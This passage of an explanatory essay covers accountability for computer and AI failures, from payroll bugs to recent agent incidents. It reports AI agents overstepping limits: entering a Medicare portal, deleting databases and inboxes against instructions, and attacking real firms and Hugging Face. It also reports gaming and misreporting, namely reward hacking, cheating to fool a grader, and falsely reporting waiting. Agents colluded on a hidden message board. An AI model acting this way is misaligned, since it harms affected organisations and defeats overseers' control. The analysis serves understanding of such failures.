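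Nissenbaum's second barrier is the belief that bugs are unavoidable, which developers can use to avoid responsibility for their mistakes. Large programs in general do have unavoidable bugs, but a particular bug may have been preventable. The VA's programmers, for example, could easily have made the computer reject forms without code 77. Developers may also be able to limit the damage from a fault even if nobody could have foreseen it, as CrowdStrike could have done by sending its update to a few customers first.

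People can also use the computer as a scapegoat. An employee who tells the storeman that "it was the computer" is right in the sense that the computer calculated his pay and printed the cheque. But this answer ends the enquiry before it reaches anyone who could explain the mistake or prevent the next one.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. A software company can own a program and profit from it while its licence terms make customers bear the cost of failures. Making the company liable would give it a reason to find faults, even if nobody could say which programmer had made them. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues considered the effort to restore accountability still incomplete, 26 years after Nissenbaum's essay.

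Her barriers mostly explain how blame disappears, but it can also fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the operator similarly absorbs blame, which protects the system and its designers. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where the operators and pilots had limited control over what the automation did, or limited knowledge of it.

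Investigators sometimes look beyond the operator, as the BEA did after Air France 447. The clearest example of misplaced blame may be Horizon, where subpostmasters went to prison for shortfalls that the software had created. Elish's cases illustrate a pattern, but we cannot tell from them how common it is. An operator may also deserve some of the blame. A reasonable test is whether she had the information, time and power to act differently. The operator in Tyler who resumed the Therac-25 treatment had the power, but the machine had indicated that the patient had received too small a dose.

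### The slide attributed to IBM

People now quote the 1979 slide on computers and accountability in discussions of AI, but its origin is uncertain. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the picture to a Twitter user who posted it in February 2017 and said it came from internal training. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about it, and an archivist replied that he had searched for it several times without success. The slide may still be genuine, because branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived, but it is poor evidence of what IBM believed in 1979.

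The slide's argument does not depend on who wrote it, but its two lines need a premise between them:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Whoever or whatever makes a management decision must be accountable for it.
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The first premise is hard to dispute, at least for the computers of 1979. A payroll program cannot apologise, pay damages or fear dismissal. It may be able to print the rule it applied, but it cannot justify the rule.

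The second premise is more doubtful. People want accountable decision-makers so that someone has a reason to be careful, can explain the decision and will make amends if it was wrong. A person who answers for a computer's decisions can fill that role. In GAO's stock-control example, managers answer for the reorder level that the computer applies. A weaker premise, that *some person* must be accountable for every management decision, would serve the same purpose and still allow a computer to make decisions. The HEW committee's proposal to name one person responsible for each system roughly meets this requirement.

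Someone defending the slide could reply that the named person might be accountable in name only. A manager who answers for a million decisions a day by a program he cannot understand or stop has become Elish's crumple zone. This is a good objection to naming a figurehead, but it does not rule out every decision by a computer. It implies that the named person should be able to examine and correct the program's decisions, and to stop the program. By that standard, a manager could let a computer reorder pins but might be wrong to let it dismiss staff, since he could not undo much of the harm.

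The conclusion also came late. Three years before the date on the slide, GAO's audit had found government computers taking many actions without review. Whether those actions included "management decisions" depends on what the phrase means. If it covers only decisions about policy and staff, managers in 1979 could have followed the slide's rule and still let computers issue wrong bills.

### Air Canada's chatbot

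Air Canada made a related argument to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. According to the tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights in November 2022 after his grandmother's death when a chatbot on the airline's website suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada did not allow this. Excerpts from the ruling on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) show that he paid C$794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 to return. He applied for the discount on 17 November, within the 90 days the chatbot had given him.

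CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the man spent another two and a half months trying to get a partial refund. In February 2023 he sent the airline a screenshot of the conversation, and it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". According to Business Law Today, the airline also told him that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. It was therefore willing to correct the fault for future customers but not to give him the refund he sought.

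Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The passage quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, shows that the airline did not explain this argument and that the tribunal took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Many accounts present that description as the airline's own claim. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued, unsuccessfully, that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site.

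The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* explains that this required five findings: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, it gave him untrue or misleading information, it did so negligently, he relied on the information, and he lost money as a result. He received $650.88 in damages, somewhat less than the roughly $880 he would have saved at the fares he said an employee had quoted him by telephone.

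Air Canada's liability depended on negligence. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, the tribunal found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The ruling therefore does not make a company pay for every wrong answer. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might argue that it had taken reasonable care and that some mistakes were unavoidable, which is Nissenbaum's barrier of bugs. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law on tools that companies program in advance. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, whose rulings do not bind the courts.

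California has since dealt with the airline's excuse by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or that the AI did not cause it. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case.

Proving it takes effort. Moffatt waited about 15 months from his application to the ruling to recover $650.88. If a chatbot misled 100 customers in the same way and only one persisted, the airline would repay one per cent of the $65,088 they lost. Liability can make a company more careful only if enough victims know about the mistake and persist in complaining.

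### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools to reach a goal. While researching medical spending, the agent gained access to non-public data in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government could not have complained about the mistake because it did not know of it. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

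Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that operates the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September. Of the 88 days between the breach and the shutdown, about 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, 29 more before it told anyone in the Australian government, and five after that.

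Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29 days to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify people even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had recently alerted New South Wales to another one within 48 hours.

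Checking the facts before notifying people can spare them false alarms, but it leaves them unable to protect themselves in the meantime. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's e-mail. Correction therefore depended on OpenAI disclosing a problem its own system had caused. The Post Office was in a similar position with Horizon's faults and kept quiet about them, whereas OpenAI disclosed the breach, though it took four weeks and e-mailed a public inbox.

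Kwon did not blame the agent. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. A week earlier, OpenAI had apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and written that one way it intended to "take accountability" was to help Australia develop ways to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. This promise about future conduct does not settle whether OpenAI owes anyone compensation or has broken the law.

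ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. A crime may be harder to establish than Air Canada's liability. Carelessness was enough to make the airline pay, but criminal offences often require intention or knowledge, and OpenAI maintained that its models had taken actions it did not intend.

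The government was also considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have affected the 54 days before the discovery, which OpenAI could have shortened only by watching its agents more closely.

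## Mistakes that begin in the machine

OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal without anyone at the company telling it to. Almost every other failure described so far began with something a person typed, wrote or forgot, such as the typist's 21, the missing check for code 77 or the server that Knight Capital's technician overlooked.

The 1970s argument assumed that a computer does only what people tell it to do, so whenever it goes wrong, somebody must have given it a bad rule or bad data. Mellin had said much the same of the Army's machines in 1957. This premise was never quite true, because parts also break, as when a faulty chip put the false 2s into NORAD's messages. But once engineers replace a broken chip, the computer follows its instructions again. The premise is more doubtful for AI models, because people train them instead of writing out what they should do.

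### Programmed and learned behaviour

A programmer writes every step of a payroll program. If the program multiplies hours by the wrong rate, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it.

The developers of a language model write the procedure that trains it, not the model itself, which is a huge set of numbers. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in many texts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers a little each time to make the right word more likely. In a later stage, *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make whatever scored well more likely. The finished model may write good computer code, but a developer who looks through its numbers will not find a rule for doing so, or a wrong line to correct. The model can therefore have a fault that matches no particular human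 error.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent at work in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had an administrator's account on the company's chat system. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply. Nobody had told it to rename the account, but it could do so only because somebody had given it an administrator's powers.

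### Wiener's warning about purposes

Norbert Wiener had rejected the premise by 1960, in the article that contains his argument about timing. He wrote that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and cited programs that learned to play checkers. A simple program chose its moves by giving fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility. A learning program reviewed its past games and changed the weights to those that best matched winning. The programmer had chosen the factors but not the weights, so he no longer had an effective understanding of how the machine chose its moves.

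Wiener then imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from a war game, and somebody would have to decide what counted as winning. If the game awarded points for enemy bases destroyed but not for survivors at home, the machine might learn to win on points at the expense of the country's survival. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener warned that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

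OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a harmless example from about ten years ago. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it kept hitting the same ones and did not finish the race. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

A defender of the old premise could fairly answer that somebody chose the scoring in the boat race, and that the machine did exactly what the scoring rewarded. The same is true of the war game. But the designers' mistake was much harder to see than the VA's. Anyone who read the VA's program carefully could have worked out that it would pay the top rate whenever code 77 was missing. The boat race's designers had to watch the boat to find out that awarding points for targets would lead it to go round in circles.

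### Can every failure be a human error?

The defender can also argue that even if nobody chose a bad score, people chose the training tasks, gave the agent its permissions and put it to work, and any of these choices can be an error. This is a good argument about responsibility, since a company should not escape blame just because its machine learned something unexpected. As a claim about causes, however, it is impossible to refute, because somebody has always decided to use the machine. If a cashier with excellent references steals from the till, her employer in some sense caused the theft by hiring her, but few people would say that hiring her was a mistake.

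A more useful test is to imagine correcting the person's mistake and ask what would happen next. Changing the storeman's grade from 21 to 12 would end the overpayments completely, because the wrong grade *directed* the computer to issue every bad cheque. Giving the agent an administrator account only *permitted* the failure. Taking the account away would have prevented the renaming, but the agent might have done something equally strange with a normal account.

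Amplification concerns mistakes that direct the machine. When a mistake merely permits a failure, some of the harm has another source.

### A hundred steps at 99 per cent

Even a low rate of the machine's own errors matters if it takes many steps in a row. Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. As Wang and colleagues point out, the chance of success is already below half at 69 steps. If the agent got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of completing all 100 would be about 90 per cent.

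The calculation applies equally to a clerk who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. In practice the clerk will often notice a mistake and go back to fix it, which the calculation does not account for. It also holds only if errors are independent and the hundredth step is no harder than the first.

Wang and colleagues use a simple model, with invented figures, to illustrate how much recovery matters. At each step, a run that is going well has a 3 per cent chance of going wrong, and a run that has gone wrong has a 5 per cent chance of failing for good. If the agent never corrects a mistake, only about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25 per cent chance of repairing the mistake at each step, about six in ten survive. The agent that can repair mistakes does better than the one in the 37 per cent calculation, although it goes wrong three times as often.

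Whether real agents recover from a mistake seems to depend on whether they are alerted to it. *ASIWorld* (2026) tested agents in a simulated survival world and found that most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse at long tasks when no error message prompted them.

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by teams of AI agents answering questions. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and no response completely removed the mistake. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem returned in another form. The study includes only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover and succeed. Claude, an AI model,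 did the classifying, and no person has yet checked a sample of its work.

The 37 per cent can rise or fall if errors are not independent. An agent that gets every step wrong in one run out of 100, and makes no mistakes in the other 99, still gets 99 per cent of its steps right. But it also completes 99 per cent of its tasks, because the errors all fall in the same run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability dropped unexpectedly fast as tasks grew longer. It concluded that errors are positively correlated and that this makes long tasks exponentially less reliable. The example shows that correlation alone need not have this effect. Long tasks become less reliable if one mistake makes the next more likely, or if later steps are harder.

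There is some evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier work, and its later answers became less accurate. They also cite an older coding agent, built on GPT-4, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time overall but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. The second result is weaker evidence, because difficult code could cause both the first failure and the later ones.

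### What time horizons can show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents on whole tasks rather than steps. It defines a task's length as the time a person needs to complete it. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

If an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 32 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of about three and a quarter hours, and would reach 99 per cent reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

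The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that this constant rate fitted METR's results well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since changed his mind. The real success curves are flatter. By Zhao's estimates, nine of the ten leading models in METR's newer data had an 80 per cent horizon at most a quarter as long as their 50 per cent horizon. Agents therefore succeed at long tasks more often than a constant rate predicts, and Ord concluded that they become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

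Zhao shows that the curves cannot prove this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 per cent chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 41 per cent of two-hour tasks, since the average of 0.9² and 0.1² is 0.41. The second hour looks far safer than the first because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the failure rate does not fall within any single task.

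Running the same task twice can help tell these explanations apart. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour task of the same kind once, and in the example each probability is 41 per cent. If the agent succeeds on both short runs more often than on the single long one, longer tasks must be harder per minute.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, none of the main results showed a falling rate. The results for five leading models in the older data pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method assumes that repeated runs are independent and that difficulty does not vary with length in other ways. Even a rising rate would not prove that mistakes build on one another, since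 long tasks might just be harder.

The 37 per cent figure is therefore a poor forecast for any real agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists how errors accumulate over long runs as an open question. But the calculation does show that an agent can fail often on long tasks even when nobody has given it a bad instruction.

### Agents that deleted things

An agent with access to real files can do more damage than one that fails a test. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes several cases. In one, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude, took nine seconds to delete a company database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder was watching but could not stop it. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it quoted a rule against irreversible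 commands and stated that it had broken that rule.

That answer is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The deletion does show that an agent can break a rule in its instructions against deleting data, whereas an ordinary payroll program with a working limit of $500 cannot print a cheque for $501.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her e-mail. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. She had tested the agent on a small dummy inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. She called trusting it a "rookie mistake". Two months earlier, a user had reportedly asked Google's Antigravity to sort through his files, and it deleted everything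 on a hard drive. He too accepted part of the blame.

People made mistakes in these cases, at least by giving an agent the power to destroy data they needed to keep, but nobody asked for the deletions. A careless human assistant with the same access might have lost some files, but probably wouldn't have emptied a whole drive when asked to tidy it. These cases therefore involve both human and machine error, because people made the harm possible and the destructive step began in the machine.

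Amazon disputes a similar account of its coding assistant, Kiro. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 an engineer let Kiro try to fix a problem by itself, and that it disrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours. Amazon said the cause was a misconfigured role (the settings that determine what a user or tool may do), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same trouble. If so, a person made the mistake that allowed the disruption. But permissions explain only what Kiro could do, and ICAEW's summary does not settle why it chose a disruptive fix.

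Amazon's retail website also suffered several outages in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one incident had involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

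By Amazon's account, this failure began with a human mistake, as in the 1970s argument. Someone left outdated information on a wiki page, the agent passed it on, and the engineer trusted it. Correcting the page would have prevented the incident. It is less clear that the agent amplified the mistake, because an engineer who found the old page himself might have done the same thing, though he might also have noticed its date.

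### Real companies in a simulated test

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers to learn what safeguards the models need. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to attack fictional companies. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside firm, Irregular, had left it with access. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026, it found six in which Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

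The confusion was the reverse of NORAD's in November 1979, when screens showed a simulated attack as if it were real. Claude encountered real companies after being told to expect only simulated ones.

The three models involved did not respond alike:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs its written reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
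- Mythos 5 released harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- A research model compromised one company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the evidence mostly supports it. The models acted on a false statement about internet access, much as a payroll program acts on a wrong code, and they got out through a connection that people had left open. Closing it would have kept all six runs inside the simulation.

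This is also amplification in the strict sense, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a human tester who had to go to such lengths to release the code would probably have realized that the exercise was no longer a simulation. The same misconfiguration would therefore have done less harm with a human tester. Opus 4.7 continued after the false statement had stopped misleading it, so part of that failure was the model's own. The research model chose to stop, which suggests that the models behaved differently because of what they had learned, though Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

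### The Hugging Face breach

The larger incident that prompted Anthropic's review took place earlier in July, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. The agents gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

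OpenAI's staff had made several mistakes. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 were about 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could neither succeed nor safely give up kept looking for other routes. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. Its later experiments suggested that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make such break-ins more than 100 times less likely.

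Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also missed warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

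None of these mistakes was an instruction to break into another company. That behaviour most likely came from training, and Wiener's warning applies closely here because the developers wanted the tasks done but rewarded high marks. Agents sometimes obtained those marks by cheating. One was supposed to recreate a software package but got hold of the original and submitted a copy. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high mark more likely, so it strengthened the cheating too. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible.

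The attack did not improve the agents' marks. Many had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they expected OpenAI's scoring program to check how they had found the answer, so they sought Hugging Face's data to help them fool the program. It made no such check. The agents based this expectation partly on a published description of the test, and their instructions also stated that other methods would fail. A misleading human statement and a machine's wrong inference thus both contributed to the attack.

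Other agents' messages then helped the attack spread. At its height, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined in. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead when another posted "GO" and a deadline. Some agents in the same test refused to take part, so the behaviour was not inevitable.

The best evidence that this was more than amplified human error is what happened when OpenAI tried to fix it. By 8 July, the company had rebuilt the shared system that the agents were misusing, which wiped an earlier message board. That day, agents regained access to the internet and set up a new board. OpenAI had corrected a human mistake, a weakness in its own security, but the behaviour returned by another route. By contrast, when the Navy finally corrected its demand file, the computer had no tendency to restore the cancelled orders.

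OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The evidence about training is still incomplete. OpenAI says only that reinforced cheating "may have contributed", and the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause.

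### Where the mistakes began

These incidents can be classified by asking what correcting the human mistake would have achieved. By that test, Amazon's outage was an ordinary human error passed on by a machine, and Anthropic's incidents were mainly amplified human error. The deletions and the Hugging Face breach combined human and machine error, because people made the harm possible and the machines took harmful steps that nobody had specified.

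The clearest examples of mistakes that were not human errors come from experiments. Of the 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, 40 began when an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision, 25 began when an agent made something up, and only four began with a defective task description. An investigator who accepted the 1970s premise would have checked the task description first, but in this sample the fault was usually elsewhere. Real users probably give agents worse instructions than the designers of these tests did, so the share of human errors is likely to be higher outside the laboratory.

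People can also easily make the reverse mistake and blame the AI for a fault in ordinary software. The data that Wang and colleagues used included 58 runs of one system. In 26 of them, a supplier's content filter crashed the agent in charge, and in 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The people who first labelled the failures blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

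## Whether automation adds more error than it removes

Knight Capital, Horizon and the Hugging Face breach are well known because they were failures, while computers that printed correct bills and paid correct wages on the same days got no attention. People who judge computers by their disasters may therefore think they are less reliable than they are. Even if the saying correctly describes what happens when a computer carries out a mistake, it could still be a bad guide for deciding whether to replace a clerk, a prescription pad or a driver with one.

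### The case for the computer

A wages clerk who multiplies hours by an hourly rate several hundred times a week will sometimes make mistakes that a correct payroll program would not. Clerks also misread handwriting, skip lines and get tired, so even a computer that only does arithmetic can prevent many small mistakes.

Repairs, such as the Navy's correction of its demand file, also spread as widely as faults. A program can therefore improve for years while clerks keep making slips at about the same rate. This argument is weaker for programs that change often, because each change can add a fault, as Knight's 2005 change to Power Peg did.

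Publicity also distorts the comparison. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a workplace safety reference, notes that most computer failures in industry injure nobody and become public only when they are of general interest. This selective publicity hides small failures as well as routine successes, so it does not show that computers are more reliable than their reputation suggests.

The technology writer Om Malik, in an April 2026 essay, cites research suggesting that people expect machines to perform consistently and judge an AI system's failures more harshly than a person's. He argues that human error is the more immediate danger, and gives the example of the 2021 outage that took down Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for six hours after someone ran a command that a colleague should have reviewed. But this example supports the joke, because one person's mistake could take down three services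 only because computers carried it out.

### How often, how much and when

Whether a computer does more harm than the people it replaces depends on how often errors occur, how much harm each one does, and how that harm is distributed. A computer can improve one of these and worsen another.

Suppose a firm pays 10,000 people every week. Its clerks make 100 errors a week, each overpaying one person by $50. The firm then buys a computer, and its staff make only ten such errors a week entering data. But about once every 200 weeks, somebody enters a wrong figure in the table of hourly rates, and the computer overpays all 10,000 people by $50.

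| Over 200 weeks | Clerks | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20,000 | 1,991 |
| Average harm per error | $50 | $301 |
| Total harm | $1,000,000 | $599,500 |
| Harm in the worst week | About $6,400 | $500,000 |

The computer amplifies error in this example, since the average error does six times as much harm as before. It still saves the firm about $400,000, because there are 90 per cent fewer errors. The firm would be better off with the clerks only if the bad week came more often than about once in 111 weeks, or if it could not survive losing $500,000 at once, as Knight Capital could not survive its loss.

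A one-year trial of the computer would probably miss the problem. The chance of 52 weeks without a bad one is 0.995 to the power of 52, or about 77 per cent, and in such a year the firm would see its losses fall by 90 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the long run. A newspaper reader would instead overestimate the computer's losses, because the papers would report only the bad week.

The worst case also affects people differently. A worker who has to repay $50 after the bad week is no worse off than one whom a clerk overpaid, because the firm bears the concentrated loss. When employers share a hiring system, the loss can fall on one applicant instead.

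### Prescriptions in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the few measurements of error before and after computers arrived. With computerised order entry, a doctor types a prescription into a computer instead of writing it by hand. According to Bates, a Harvard physician who helped lead research on these systems, two studies of hospital patients had found that about half of medication errors occurred when the drug was ordered, so ordering was a good place to start.

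*Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (Bates, Leape, Cullen and colleagues, 1998) tested such a system in two intensive care and four general care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the trial (2011). The researchers counted serious medication errors that reached the patient. An error counted as serious if it injured the patient or could have.

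| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Could have injured the patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Total | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

About 86 per cent of the 55 per cent fall in errors came from errors that had hurt nobody. The fall in injuries was small enough to be due to chance. If the computer had no effect on injuries, a difference at least that large would turn up in about 37 per cent of such studies. The fall could also be a real reduction that the study was too small to establish.

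The share of these errors that injured someone rose from 44 to 80 per cent. This could have happened without amplification if the computer mostly removed harmless errors, because the remaining ones would be more harmful on average even though the computer had made none of them worse. A rise in average harm per error is therefore evidence of amplification only if the same kind of error does more damage than it used to.

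There is some doubt about the total as well, because every unit had the computer in the second period and the researchers could not compare them with units that still used paper. Errors fell at every stage of giving medicines, perhaps because clear orders also help pharmacists and nurses, or because the hospital had improved in other ways. A team-based programme that changed the pharmacists' role is a less likely explanation, since the half of the units that also tried it saw no additional benefit.

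Seven years later, Koppel, Metlay, Cohen and colleagues (2005), in *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors*, looked for the mistakes that such systems make easier. They noted that few researchers had done so, although published studies reported that the systems reduced medication errors by up to 81 per cent. Broder, in *Study*, reports that the team spent two years at a 705-bed teaching hospital, holding five focus groups and 32 individual interviews and surveying 261 staff.

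A study of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) identified 22 situations in which the system made an error more likely. One group involved fragmented information, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the study (2011). For example, a doctor who sees only some of a patient's drugs on one screen might prescribe another that conflicts with the rest. Relias Media's *CPOE leads to other errors if implemented improperly* adds that medicines could reach patients late when the computer was down. Paper orders can also be delayed, but a computer failure can hold up every order at once.

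Critics quickly objected that the researchers had studied only one hospital, which used a system first developed in the late 1960s (American Medical News, 2005). The US government agency AHRQ had funded the study, but its *Patient Safety/Quality* also noted the limits of evidence from one hospital and one product. Koppel himself told American Medical News that programmers could improve the software and "make it more responsive to the practice of better medicine".

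The two studies are compatible because Bates and colleagues measured how often errors happened, while Koppel and colleagues catalogued ways in which they could happen. A system that creates 22 new opportunities for error can still reduce the total number of errors if the new ones happen less often than the ones it prevents. The catalogue is not enough to tell whether this happened, because it has no matching list for paper and no rate of injuries for either method.

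Later research has the same limitation. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* analysed 2,522 reports of medication errors. Common errors involving computers were orders sent to the wrong place, wrong doses and duplicate orders. Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use* reports that 51.9 per cent of the ordering errors, which came from six sites, were related to the computer system.

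That percentage is the share of errors that involved the computer, and it doesn't show whether the computer increased or reduced the total. Suppose a hospital made 1,000 ordering errors a year on paper and makes 400 with a computer, 208 of which involve the computer. The computer is then involved in 52 per cent of errors, but the hospital makes 60 per cent fewer of them. If the hospital instead made 2,000 errors after the change, 1,040 of them involving the computer, the share would still be 52 per cent, but the total would have doubled.

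### Cars without drivers

Crashes are easier to compare, at least for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes how many miles they travel. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) used 56.7 million of these miles to compare Waymo's crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places.

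Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which caused injuries 96 per cent less often. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types the researchers examined.

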